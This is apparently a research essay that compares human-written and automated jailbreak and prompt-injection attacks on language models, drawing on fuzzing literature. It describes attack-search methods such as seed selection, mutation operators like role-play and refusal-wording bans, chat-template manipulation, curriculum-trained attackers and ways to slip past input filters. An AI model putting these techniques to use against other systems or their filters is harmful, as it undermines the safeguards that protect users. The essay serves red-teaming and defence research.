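OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, then replayed the competition's human attacks on the new model. OpenAI reports that none of them worked, and that one apparent success was a grading error. People had written these attacks in the last quarter of 2025 and the announcement came in mid-July 2026, so the collection stopped being useful for finding weaknesses in OpenAI's newest model in less than ten months.

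GPT‑Red could still break GPT‑5.6 in the same scenarios, in about 3.8% of attempts according to The Decoder, which points out that attackers can try many times. A developer who only replayed the stored attacks would have missed these failures. This is a strong argument for running new attacks against each new model, but the replay doesn't show what people would find if they wrote those attacks.

The same thing happened with Google's models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their benchmark, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that had beaten a robust model worked on other models much more often than the rest did. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models,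 worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Most of the benchmark came from attacks on the weaker models, because people had broken those models more often. Such a collection will probably lose its value quickly as models improve. The human attacks that beat a team's most robust model should stay useful longest, although 44 attacks are a small sample.

Later models have continued to do better on outside tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external indirect prompt injection benchmark. Neither result compares human attackers with automated ones. If a benchmark consists of fixed attacks, a record score may also be partly due to the age of those attacks.

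### Whether people fall behind as models improve

People might fall behind automated attackers as models become more capable, even if the two are evenly matched today. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They first retrained the attacking models not to refuse, then ran four automated methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench goals. A goal counted as reached if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and they counted only the best method for each pairing.

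More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. The researchers measured capability with MMLU‑Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. To describe the pattern, they converted each score *x*, expressed as a fraction, to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), a quantity called the logit. If *a* is the attacker's score, *t* the target's and *s* the share of goals reached, their median curve is

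logit(*s*) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79.

The researchers then used this curve to forecast the success of a human attacker with an assumed MMLU‑Pro score of 89.8%. The forecast success rate is about 64% against a target that scores 80%, 31% against an equally capable target, 11% against one that scores 95% and 2% against one that scores 98%. An automated attacker can avoid this decline if its developers keep rebuilding it on newer models.

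No human attacker took part in the study, so the forecast depends on treating a person as a language model with a particular test score. A multiple-choice test is a crude measure of skill at attacking models. Panfilov and colleagues found that success was more closely related to scores in the social sciences than to those in science and engineering, and they suggest that persuasion may matter. They also acknowledge that four methods can't represent everything people do, and that people who discover a trick while pursuing one harmful goal can reuse it for others. People can also use newer models to help them, so their ability isn't necessarily fixed.

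The 2025 competition offers a rough check on the forecast, because many of the same people attacked models of different capability. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and how often attacks on it succeeded (−0.31, not statistically significant). A sample of 13 models could easily miss a real effect, and within the Claude family the more capable models were more robust. But differences between developers mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet people succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. Four early Llama models in Panfilov and colleagues' study were also much more robust than their capability predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them.

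GPT‑Red is another exception, this time among attackers. It outperformed GPT‑5.5, the model it came from, so specialized practice can improve an attacker beyond what its general ability would predict. The same could be true of an expert human attacker.

Automated attackers also fall behind if nobody updates them. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes directly into the chat. OpenAI intends to train stronger successors to GPT‑Red. The advantage over a human team is that OpenAI can train a new attacker for each generation of models, as long as it keeps paying to do so.

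Panfilov and colleagues noted in 2025 that several strategies discovered by people, such as spreading a request over several turns or splitting it into pieces, did not emerge naturally from automated methods. Once people had found these strategies, they worked on many models, and programs could use them too. For example, Crescendo, one of the four automated methods in the study, spreads a request over several turns.

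## The case for starting automated search from human-written attacks

In the middle position, people supply the ideas for attacks, and programs produce and test thousands of variations. On this view, a stored human attack can still be useful after it stops working. In a 2023 example from Yu and colleagues, a human-written jailbreak worked on one version of GPT‑3.5 Turbo but failed on the next. After the researchers added text in front of it, it worked on both.

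Their program, GPTFuzzer, automates this kind of repair. The models it attacked are long out of date, but the study includes an unusually direct test of how much the starting seeds matter.

### How GPTFuzzer works

GPTFuzzer starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had posted online. Each template describes a scenario and leaves a gap for a harmful question, so it can be reused with any question. GPTFuzzer runs its fuzzing loop on these templates and adds a new template to the corpus only if a judge decides that it made the target model comply.

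Picking a template involves a trade-off between those that have done well and those the search has hardly tried. One common solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

score = *r̄* + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the seed's average reward, *N* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the search has picked this seed. The constant *c* sets how much weight to give to rarely picked seeds. The second term shrinks each time the search picks the seed and grows slowly when the search picks others.

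Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the search has run for 100 rounds. A seed with an average reward of 0.3 over 30 picks scores 0.57, and a second seed that failed on its only pick scores 1.07, so the search tries the second seed again. After six more failures, the second seed's score falls to 0.54 and the search returns to the first.

This rule can still get stuck on an early success. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, explains that most new templates then descend from a few ancestors, which makes them less varied. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges its templates in a tree, with each one below the template it came from. It works down the tree using the same kind of score, but sometimes stops partway so that older templates can be selected again. It also reduces the reward for templates deep in the tree.

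Top-five success is the share of 100 questions that at least one of the search's five best templates got the model to answer. On Llama‑2‑7B‑Chat, it was 55% with random picks, 81% with the UCB rule and 87% with the tree.

ChatGPT carries out the mutations. It can write a new scenario in a similar style, merge two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten a template or rephrase it. Merging was the most effective mutation when used alone, with top-five success of 72%, but using all five was more effective.

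To build the judge, the researchers labeled 7,700 replies by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of them. It was much faster than GPT‑4 and agreed with the human labels on 96% of the remaining replies, compared with 92% for GPT‑4.

Feedback from the judge seems essential to the search. GPTFuzzer compared its method with a baseline in which ChatGPT rewrote the best human template five times without learning how the target had responded. These rewrites did about as well as the human templates, and their top-five success rate on the Llama 2 models stayed below 20%. GPTFuzzer's own templates reached about 80% on the largest Llama 2 model, although the search had not targeted that model.

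### What better seeds bought

Together, the 77 human-written templates got Llama‑2‑7B‑Chat to answer only 54 of 100 harmful questions, and 47 of the templates never worked. Yu and colleagues then ran GPTFuzzer on each of the other 46 questions, with up to 500 queries per question and four sets of seeds. In a second test, they gave it 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across all 100 questions.

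| Starting seeds | Hard questions solved, of 46 | Average queries | Top-five success on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best | 46 | 22 | 96% |
| The 30 that had ever worked | 45 | 106 | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 87% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 93% |

When run on one question at a time, the search solved every question starting from the five best seeds, and fewer than half starting from the failed ones. With the best five it averaged 22 queries per question, but that leaves out the queries used to identify them, since the researchers had first tried all 77 templates on every question. Adding those 77 queries brings the average to about 100, still well below the 178 needed with all the seeds.

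In the second test, the gap nearly closed, and the failed seeds did slightly better than the full set. The paper gives only one result for each set of seeds, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger budget closed the gap, but 50,000 queries shared among 100 questions is 500 per question, the same limit as in the first test. Feedback may explain more. In the first test, each run ended with its first success and GPTFuzzer discarded every failure, so the corpus never grew and every attempt was a single mutation of the original seeds. In the second test, a template that worked on any of the 100 questions joined the corpus for further mutation, so success on an easy question could lead to a template that also worked on a hard one.

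The results fit this explanation. In the second test, the five best templates developed from failed seeds left seven questions unanswered, so they must have solved at least 39 of the 46 hard ones. GPTFuzzer had solved only 21 of them when it started from the same seeds and worked on one question at a time.

Good seeds therefore mostly made the search faster. They also improved its results when it had a small budget for one hard question and no easier questions to learn from. A tester who wants to know whether a model will give one particular forbidden answer benefits most from choosing seeds well.

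However, even the failed seeds were human-written. All but three of the 77 templates worked on at least one question when the researchers tried them on ChatGPT, so at least 44 of the 47 that failed on Llama 2 had worked on ChatGPT. They contained human ideas that were effective on another model and needed some adjustment for Llama 2. The experiment compares better human seeds with worse ones and can't show what the search would achieve without any human ideas.

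A run on another model, Vicuna‑7B, came closer to testing this. Vicuna was so easy to break that only one of the 77 templates had never worked on it. Starting from that template alone, GPTFuzzer produced one that worked on about 40% of the questions, and its five best templates together worked on more than 65%. The search could therefore make progress from a single bad seed, but the original human templates had reached 100% on the same model without any search. On ChatGPT, GPTFuzzer started from the three failed templates and produced one that worked on every question, so a small corpus is not always a serious handicap.

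Yu and colleagues admit that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structures, and that new attack patterns remain hard to find. The program was good at repairing and strengthening human-written attacks, but the study gives little reason to think that it discovered new classes of attack.

### Searches that change or drop the human seeds

Other researchers have tried to do without the collection of human jailbreaks. *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer that starts with an empty corpus. It first has a language model write up to ten new templates for each question and stores any that work. It then returns to the unanswered questions and draws on the stored templates. With at most 100 queries per question, PAPILLON succeeded on 80% of questions against GPT‑4 and 58% against Llama‑2‑7B‑Chat. The best of five rival methods reached 52% on the Llama model. The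 rivals included GPTFuzzer, which could hardly try each of its 77 seeds more than once with 100 queries.

PAPILLON starts with an empty corpus, but its mutation operators draw on human ideas. They instruct the language model to give the target a role to play or to set the question in a fictional world, both familiar from human jailbreaks. Role-play alone achieved a 76% success rate on GPT‑3.5 Turbo, and the other operators raised this to 90%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework uses human knowledge but call this reliance minimal. Writing a few instructions does take much less work than collecting 77 templates, but people still chose which class of attack the program would use.

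A more direct comparison of human and machine-written seeds appears in *AutoRed* (2025). The researchers took two existing attack methods and replaced their handcrafted or template-based seeds with prompts written by a program. The paper describes the results as an improvement, but its own table shows lower success rates in all four cases:

| Method | Target | Original seeds | Machine-written seeds |
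|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 7B | 60.8% | 56.4% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| CodeChameleon | Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| CodeChameleon | Vicuna 7B | 68.7% | 41.1% |

If the table is correct, the original seeds were clearly better for CodeChameleon and made little difference to AutoDAN, a genetic search. Because the text contradicts the table, this is weak evidence for either side.

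*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept a starting set of jailbreak templates and improved the search instead. Given 4,000 queries each for 200 HarmBench questions, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded against GPT‑4o on 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 28%. GPTFuzzer reached only 69% with five times as many queries, so search quality mattered a great deal.

To find out why, the researchers removed one feature at a time. The most important was a rule for abandoning a new template early if it keeps failing, so that the program doesn't use up queries trying it on every question. Without this rule, the success rate fell from 98% to 31%.

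Two of the new mutations also made a large difference. One adds rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal, an idea from earlier research on jailbreaks. Without it, the success rate fell to 69%. The other gives a language model a series of changes that improved one template and has it change another in the same way. Removing this mutation reduced the rate to 61%. In this test, reusing the search's own discoveries helped at least as much as adding a known trick.

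TEMPLATEFUZZ, by Shen and colleagues, uses a model's default chat template as its seed instead of a jailbreak. The template is the formatting around a conversation that marks where each message begins and who is speaking. The program mutates parts of the template, for instance by changing the labels that identify the speakers. Before mutation, the default template produced no successful attacks on Llama‑2‑7B‑Chat.

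With up to 50 queries per question, TEMPLATEFUZZ got this model to answer 45 of 50 harmful questions, compared with 20 for TurboFuzzLLM and eight for GPTFuzzer. A harmless seed can therefore lead to better results than a collection of jailbreaks, but the comparison is uneven because TEMPLATEFUZZ could alter formatting that the other two programs did not change. Altering it requires control over the chat template, which users of closed commercial models usually lack. On five such models, the researchers instead imitated the formatting inside an ordinary prompt and succeeded on 80% to 100% of questions.

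People had again done some of the work. Earlier attacks had shown that chat templates could be a weak point. Shen and colleagues decided which parts to alter and wrote three examples of each kind of change to guide a language model.

Human ideas can enter a search through its mutation operators, its examples or the choice of what to attack, so a search that starts from an empty or harmless corpus may still depend on them. Newer language models may also have been trained on many human-written jailbreaks, so even a very general instruction to attack could lead them to reuse one.

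A testing team can record where each attack came from. *CART* (2026) describes a system that starts some of its tests from a bank of curated cases. The system labels each test as a replay, adaptation or expansion of a stored case, or as self-generated. These labels help a team distinguish tests of known weaknesses from attempts to find new ones. But a self-generated test still draws on the system's list of risks and attack strategies, so the idea for it may still have come from a person.

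### Recombining the tactics of ordinary users

Most programs that start from human jailbreaks use whole prompts as seeds, but *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) breaks the prompts into tactics and recombines them. The researchers collected 16,854 adversarial prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to test the models.

The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT‑4 then searched the whole collection for these tactics and any others it could identify. Grouping tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct ones, such as adding a disclaimer or presenting harmful content as humor. These are much narrower than attack classes, so many could belong to the same class.

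To write an attack, the program samples several tactics and has a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. Two filters then remove results that drifted off topic or became harmless. The 5,688 tactics form about 16 million possible pairs, so the program can easily produce combinations that no user in the collection had tried.

The benefit was mainly variety. On GPT‑4, WildTeaming reached 79.9% of its goals, and PAIR, which doesn't start from human jailbreaks, reached 78.6%. The researchers also measured how often each method found a target number of distinct successful attacks on the same goal within 30 attempts, for each target from one to five. The average success rate across the five targets was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

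On Vicuna‑7B, the corresponding figures were 88.1% and 59.5%, while AutoDAN scored only 19.4%. A method that always finds one attack but never a second would score 20%. AutoDAN also starts from human-written jailbreaks, so human seeds do not guarantee variety. These figures count two attacks as distinct if a program rates their texts as sufficiently different, so two attacks of the same class can both count.

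It is harder to say how much more varied human tactics are than a program's. The researchers found 5,688 distinct tactics in the users' prompts and only 162 in PAIR's, but they had about 42 times as many prompts from users. An older collection of 666 jailbreak prompts allows a fairer comparison. It contained 510 distinct tactics, while PAIR's 162 came from 400 prompts, so the human collection was more varied even allowing for its size. But another collection, of 1,400 prompts based on jailbreak templates, contained only 280 tactics, so the variety depends heavily on which human attacks a team collects.

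### Whether seeded attacks are too alike

The main objection to seeding is that the attacks it produces resemble one another and are easy to block. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attack methods on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions and eight defenses, including Prompt-Guard, a small model that screens incoming prompts. The table gives the average share of questions on which each of six methods succeeded. LAA is an automated search that starts from a human-written jailbreak.

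| Method | Human-written seeds | No added defense | Prompt-Guard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |

LAA was the most successful method until the researchers added Prompt-Guard, which blocked it completely. Chu and colleagues argue that attacks developed from a fixed set of seeds share patterns that set them apart from ordinary messages. They recommend that researchers prioritize attacks that need no seeds.

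Some well-known human-written jailbreaks had become counterproductive. On Llama 3.1, three popular ones never worked, although the model answered 39% of the same questions when the researchers asked them plainly. The jailbreak itself had probably come to trigger refusals.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who plans to mutate a few famous prompts, but they don't show that human seeds are the cause. GCG uses no human seeds, and Prompt-Guard still cut its success rate from 57% to 12%, probably because GCG's gibberish strings are easy to recognize. PAIR and TAP may have held up better because their prompts read more naturally and vary more.

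A seeded search can also produce varied attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured how similar each method's successful attacks on Vicuna‑7B were to one another, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. WildTeaming and PAIR both scored 0.53, while AutoDAN scored 0.97. WildTeaming's attacks were therefore about as varied as those of PAIR, which uses no seeds, even though people had supplied all of WildTeaming's tactics. Chu and colleagues did not include WildTeaming in their comparison, so it is unclear how many of its attacks would have got past Prompt-Guard.

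A search can also test each attack against the filter and keep only those that get through. This would favor attacks that move away from the recognizable parts of their seeds, provided that the search's mutation operators can change those parts enough. Seeds that have never been public might also help, since a filter's developers are less likely to have trained it on them. These studies relied largely on jailbreaks already in circulation, so they may underestimate the value of asking people for new ones.

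## When a new seed makes more failures reachable

The value of a new human-written attack depends on what an automated search would have found without it. If the search would have found the same weakness within an hour, the attack saves at most an hour, but if the search would never have found it, the attack may be the developer's only warning. People who expect automation to win think a good program will reach nearly every attack that matters, while those who still rely on human attackers disagree. Research on fuzzing helps show which attacks a search can reach and how much effort that takes.

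### What a search can reach

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) presents the fuzzing loop as a short algorithm. Four things define a search of this kind: its seeds, mutation operators, rule for keeping inputs and budget. An input is reachable if a chain of mutations leads to it from a seed and the search would keep every input along the way.

Their example is a program that crashes only when it receives the word "bad!". It checks the four characters in order and stops at the first wrong one. The mutation operator picks one character at random and replaces it with one of 256 possible characters, so it makes any particular change about once in 1,024 tries.

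Suppose the only seed is "ball", which is two changes away from "bad!", the input that causes the crash. If the search keeps only inputs that cause a crash, it discards every halfway word and goes back to "ball" each time, so it can never produce "bad!". If a tester adds the seed "bad?", the crash is one change away, and the search should find it after about 1,024 tries.

If the search also keeps words that get further through the checks, it can go from "ball" to "badl" and then to "bad!". This takes about 2,048 tries on average, and the new seed only halves that number. Whether the search needs the seed or only finishes sooner with it therefore depends on which words it keeps.

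The reachable set doesn't account for time, so practical reach matters too. If each try produces a given input with probability *p*, the search needs 1/*p* tries on average. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 95% chance of producing that input takes about 3/*p* tries, or about 3,100 from the seed "bad?". In only 1,000 tries, the search has a 62% chance of finding the crash from "bad?" and a 26% chance from "ball", even with the more generous keeping rule.

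### Three effects of a new seed

A new seed makes more failures reachable when the search would discard every intermediate step on the way to an attack. Each try is then a single mutation of an original seed, so anything that takes two mutations is out of reach, however much computing power the search uses.

Whether a new seed makes more failures reachable is less clear when the mutation operator is a language model. The model writes one token at a time and gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could write any text in a single mutation, although some systems sample only from the likelier tokens, which rules some texts out. Nearly every text is therefore reachable from the start, and a new seed changes only how long the search takes to find it. Bad seeds can catch up with good ones, as GPTFuzzer's nearly did once the program could build on its own successes.

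What a team finds may still depend on the waiting time. Böhme and colleagues modified AFL to create AFLFast, which spends more of its tries on seeds that led to rarely visited parts of a program. They did not change the mutation operators, so by their own account AFLFast can find exactly the same bugs as AFL. Yet in eight 24-hour runs, AFLFast found three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and found six others about seven times faster.

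The chance of finding a failure also depends on how many inputs trigger it. Only one word crashes the example program, but people can phrase a jailbreak in countless ways, and the search needs only one that works. The relevant probability is therefore the total across all wordings of the attack. A language model may be quite likely to come up with the idea behind a prompt even if it is extremely unlikely to write that exact prompt.

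A seed adds nothing if the search already reaches the same place often. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small tool for inspecting compiled programs. AFL took about 30% of the paths it found through the program only once, and about 10% of them between 1,000 and 100,000 times. Another seed on one of the busy paths would have used part of the budget without reaching anything new. A reworded version of a famous role-play jailbreak is probably a seed of this kind, since a language model trained on hundreds of them will produce more without help.

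### Why feedback matters so much

A PNG image begins with a fixed eight-byte marker. Suppose a program compares all eight bytes at once and rejects the file if any is wrong. A fuzzer that starts without a PNG file has to guess the marker from 256^8 possibilities, about 1.8 × 10^19. At 10,000 tries a second, that takes about 58 million years on average. Starting the fuzzer from one valid file avoids this wait, because the file already contains the marker.

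If the fuzzer could detect each correct byte, as in the earlier four-byte example, it would need only about 2,000 guesses, which take a fifth of a second. The valid file would then save almost no time in guessing the marker.

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, described giving it a text file containing only "hello" and running it on a program that opens JPEG images. AFL detected that one value of the first byte made the program run slightly different code, so it kept that file and soon found the right second byte. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it had built a valid image, which was blank and three pixels wide. Using that image as a seed, it quickly produced many that were more interesting. But Zalewski warned that AFL would struggle to invent a PNG file without a better starting file than "hello".

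Ben Hawkes, a security researcher who collected seeds for fuzzers at Google, gives two reasons for doing so in Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus*. Good seeds save time by letting a fuzzer start close to the interesting parts of a program. They also let it get past "potentially unsolvable cliffs" where it might otherwise be stuck permanently.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on language models. Suppose an attack works only if it combines three ideas, and a mutation adds any given idea with probability 1/50. If the judge rewards only complete success, the search has to add all three ideas at once, which takes 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 tries on average. If the judge rewards each idea in turn, the search can keep a prompt with one idea, then a prompt with two, so it needs about 50 tries per idea, or 150 in all. A search that starts from a human-written seed with two of the ideas needs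 only about 50 tries under either judge.

| Starting point | What the judge rewards | Average tries | Chance of success in 100 tries | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas | Full success only | 125,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| No ideas | Each idea in turn | 150 | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| Two ideas | Either | 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The human seed makes the search 2,500 times faster when feedback is poor, but only three times faster when feedback is good. Even a well-guided search benefits from the seed if it is limited to 100 tries. This comparison simplifies real attacks, where some ideas are much harder to find than others and a judge can reward only the partial progress it can recognize.

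Human seeds should therefore matter more for attacks where failed attempts give little feedback. In a jailbreak search, a judge can give a half-compliant answer to a harmful question a middling grade, which shows that the search is getting closer. Prompt injection often gives no such signal. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the agent must take a specific action with the correct details, such as sending an email to the attacker's address, and that random attempts almost never achieve this. An outsider who learns only that the attack failed is in much the same position as the fuzzer guessing eight bytes. A developer can get better feedback, as OpenAI did by letting GPT‑Red query the defender's token probabilities. Other things being equal, outside testers therefore have more to gain from a good human seed than the developer does.

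### The rising cost of the next bug

A team whose search has stalled could also buy more computing power. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much this helps by running two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs for over four years of processor time. They counted the bugs found and measured code coverage in several ways.

Fuzzers found known bugs faster in proportion to the number of machines. On a set of 25 programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the bugs that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, or fewer, so each additional new bug required exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that runs its fuzzers on 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. To find another five, an attacker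 using the same fuzzers would need at least 100 times as many machines as the company used.

The explanation is that some bugs are vastly rarer than others. If each try exposes bug *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of bugs found in *n* tries is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*].

The search will almost certainly miss a bug with probability *pᵢ* while *n* is far below 1/*pᵢ*, and will almost certainly have found it once *n* is far above. Suppose equal numbers of bugs have probabilities around 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then makes one more group practical to find. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs spread over 32 such doublings, or about 31 new bugs per doubling.

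The result would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare. Böhme and Falk also simulated the extra machines by shortening the recorded times, which assumes that every machine could immediately use what the others had found. Real machines would do worse. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 black-box ones. They also removed the seed files supplied with 263 of the programs, because with those files the fuzzer often stopped making discoveries soon after it started. Most of the evidence therefore concerns searches that started without seed files.

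The formula also indicates how much a seed could help if it opens a new region, meaning a group of related inputs that the search has not been producing. Suppose a search finds one new failure each time its budget doubles. After a million tries, it will need about another million to find the next one. If a person then supplies a seed from a new region where failures are spread out in the same way, the first million tries there should find about 20 failures, because a million is about 2^20. Finding 20 more in the old region would take about a trillion tries.

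This assumes that the new region contains failures, including some easy ones, and that the search wouldn't soon have got there by itself. If an ordinary try has probability *p* of entering the region, the seed saves about 1/*p* tries. After a million tries, a search will already have found a region that it enters once in 10,000 tries, but almost certainly not one that it enters once in a billion.

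A fuzzer may occasionally reach a new region of a program without a new seed. Böhme and Falk ran AFL for three months on libxml2, a library that reads XML files. AFL's discoveries rose steadily with each doubling of the running time for a while, then began to rise at a different rate. Böhme and Falk don't give a cause, but AFL may have got past an obstacle into code it had been missing.

Something similar happens when a program repeats one simple attack on a language model. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) added random noise to harmful requests, sampled the replies and counted how many requests the model eventually answered. Biroli measures a request's difficulty as −ln *p*, where *p* is the average chance that a try succeeds on that request, and finds that difficulty roughly follows a bell curve across requests. The wider the curve, the faster the number of tries needed rises for harder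 requests. For Qwen2.5‑7B‑Instruct, the mean difficulty was 4.40 and the standard deviation 1.76, so a typical request takes about 80 tries and one that is two standard deviations harder takes about 2,750. For the smaller Qwen2.5‑3B‑Instruct, with a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of only 0.55, the figures are about 22 and 65.

Biroli's model, fitted to results from up to 100 variations per request, also predicted the success rate at 10,000 variations. But all the language models in the study were small, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do with a closed model. Each success was one more request answered by the same method, so the study measures how many attempts it takes to get more requests answered, not how many it takes to find new classes of attack. The results don't apply to searches such as GCG and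 PAIR, which build on their earlier attempts.

### An attacker that learns

The exponential growth in required computing power applies to a fuzzer that stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher whose response Böhme and Falk reprint, objected that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, since better mutation operators and feedback can reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning makes such improvements automatic. Each success makes similar attacks more likely, so an attack the program once had a one-in-a-million chance of writing may become routine. This is a serious objection to inferring from fuzzing that an automated attacker must soon stop finding new failures.

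But the attacker needs some success to learn from. A common training method has the attacker make a group of *K* attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the others. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. With success probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. If *s* is 1 in 10,000 and *K* is 10, only about one group in 1,000 contains both.

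In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT‑5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT‑5.6 Terra. They tested the attacker on 560 cases, with ten attempts at each. When they trained it directly against either model, it never succeeded. When they trained it against GPT‑5 nano, Luna and Terra in turn, it succeeded at least once in 93.8% of the cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

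The attacker's success depended heavily on the choice of training targets. An attacker trained on GPT‑5 nano and then Luna reached 87.5% on Luna, but one that started with the weaker GPT‑4o mini reached only 1.4%. An attacker that went straight from GPT‑5 nano to Terra reached 1.6% on Terra. Yin and colleagues recommend choosing the most robust target on which the current attacker sometimes succeeds. A program could apply that rule without human judgment.

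This attacker didn't start from a collection of human-written attacks, so a well-chosen series of targets can replace a human seed. An ordinary human seed might not have worked, because a standard human-written template never succeeded against Luna or Terra on a related benchmark and so would have given the attacker no reward to learn from. A useful seed would have had to succeed at least occasionally against the target or a similarly robust model.

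The trained attacker was a good starting point for attacking other targets. It succeeded in 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which it had never trained on, and further training raised this to 82.3%. A developer with such an attacker may need fewer human attacks each time a new model appears. However, the method requires targets of intermediate difficulty, and there may be none for a new class of attack if every available target resists all the attacker's early attempts at it.

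Research on mathematics suggests what a few outside examples can add. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this share by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that it mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. The researchers then tried three rounds of a different method, each time giving the model 20 worked solutions to problems near or just beyond the limit of its ability, followed by reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised the share to 9.8 points above that of the original models.

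The worked solutions may not explain the whole gain, since the new method also changed which problems the model practiced on. The models were also small, and mathematical answers can be judged far more reliably than jailbreaks. Still, the result suggests that a learning attacker could benefit from a few attacks it can't yet produce. It doesn't show that people have to write those attacks, because a prompted teacher model wrote the worked solutions.

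### When the missing piece is not a seed

A person can beat a program without starting from a better idea, by using a kind of move the program lacks, putting the attack somewhere the program can't write, or noticing a failure that the program's judge doesn't flag. In those cases, adding the person's attack to the corpus may help very little.

The program may instead need a new mutation operator, such as holding a conversation over several turns. Aschermann gives the example of a software fuzzer that uses the grammar of the format it tests, and so covers more code with a fraction of the computing power. An operator can improve every seed in the corpus, while a seed mainly helps with related attacks. But a person can write a seed in a minute, and a new operator may take weeks to program.

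A new channel is another place to put an attack, such as an image, a file name or the formatting around a conversation. TEMPLATEFUZZ did well partly because it could alter the chat template, which competing methods did not change. A program that can write only the text of an email cannot produce an attack hidden in a picture, however good its seeds are.

A better reward changes which attempts the search keeps or learns from. Chen and colleagues had a second language model compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate which was more likely to work, so the attacker could learn even when both had failed. On a set of banking tasks, removing this comparison reduced the success rate from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT‑4.1 nano and from 36.6% to 25.0% against the more robust GPT‑5 nano. The loss was larger where success was rarer, as expected from the example with three ideas.

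Changing the target also changes which attacks earn rewards. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes a system that periodically trains the target to resist the attacks found so far and then restarts the attacker. The old attacks then stop earning rewards, as they did for GPT‑Red. People can also reward attacks that cause other kinds of failure by adding to the list of failures a judge looks for. OpenAI's outside testers made such an addition possible when they found GPT‑4o imitating a user's voice.

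People sometimes supply a seed unintentionally. One string pattern kept recurring in the attacks from Chen and colleagues and worked on up to 70 combinations of task and goal against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trace the pattern to the examples in the attacker's instructions.

To find out what a successful human attack contributed, a team can first check whether its search program could have written the attack in the same place and form. If not, the program needs a new operator or channel. The team can then check whether the judge would have counted the result as a model failure. If both are true, the human probably contributed the idea. The team can add the attack to the corpus to see whether the search finds related failures from it.

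One attack can contribute several of these things at once. Separating them may require an experiment like *M2S*, which turned conversations into single prompts.

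## What software fuzzing shows about good seeds

Researchers can measure what seeds contribute by keeping the search program the same and changing only the seeds. Few jailbreak studies do this, but fuzzing researchers have done it on a large scale, with known bugs to count and huge collections of seed files.

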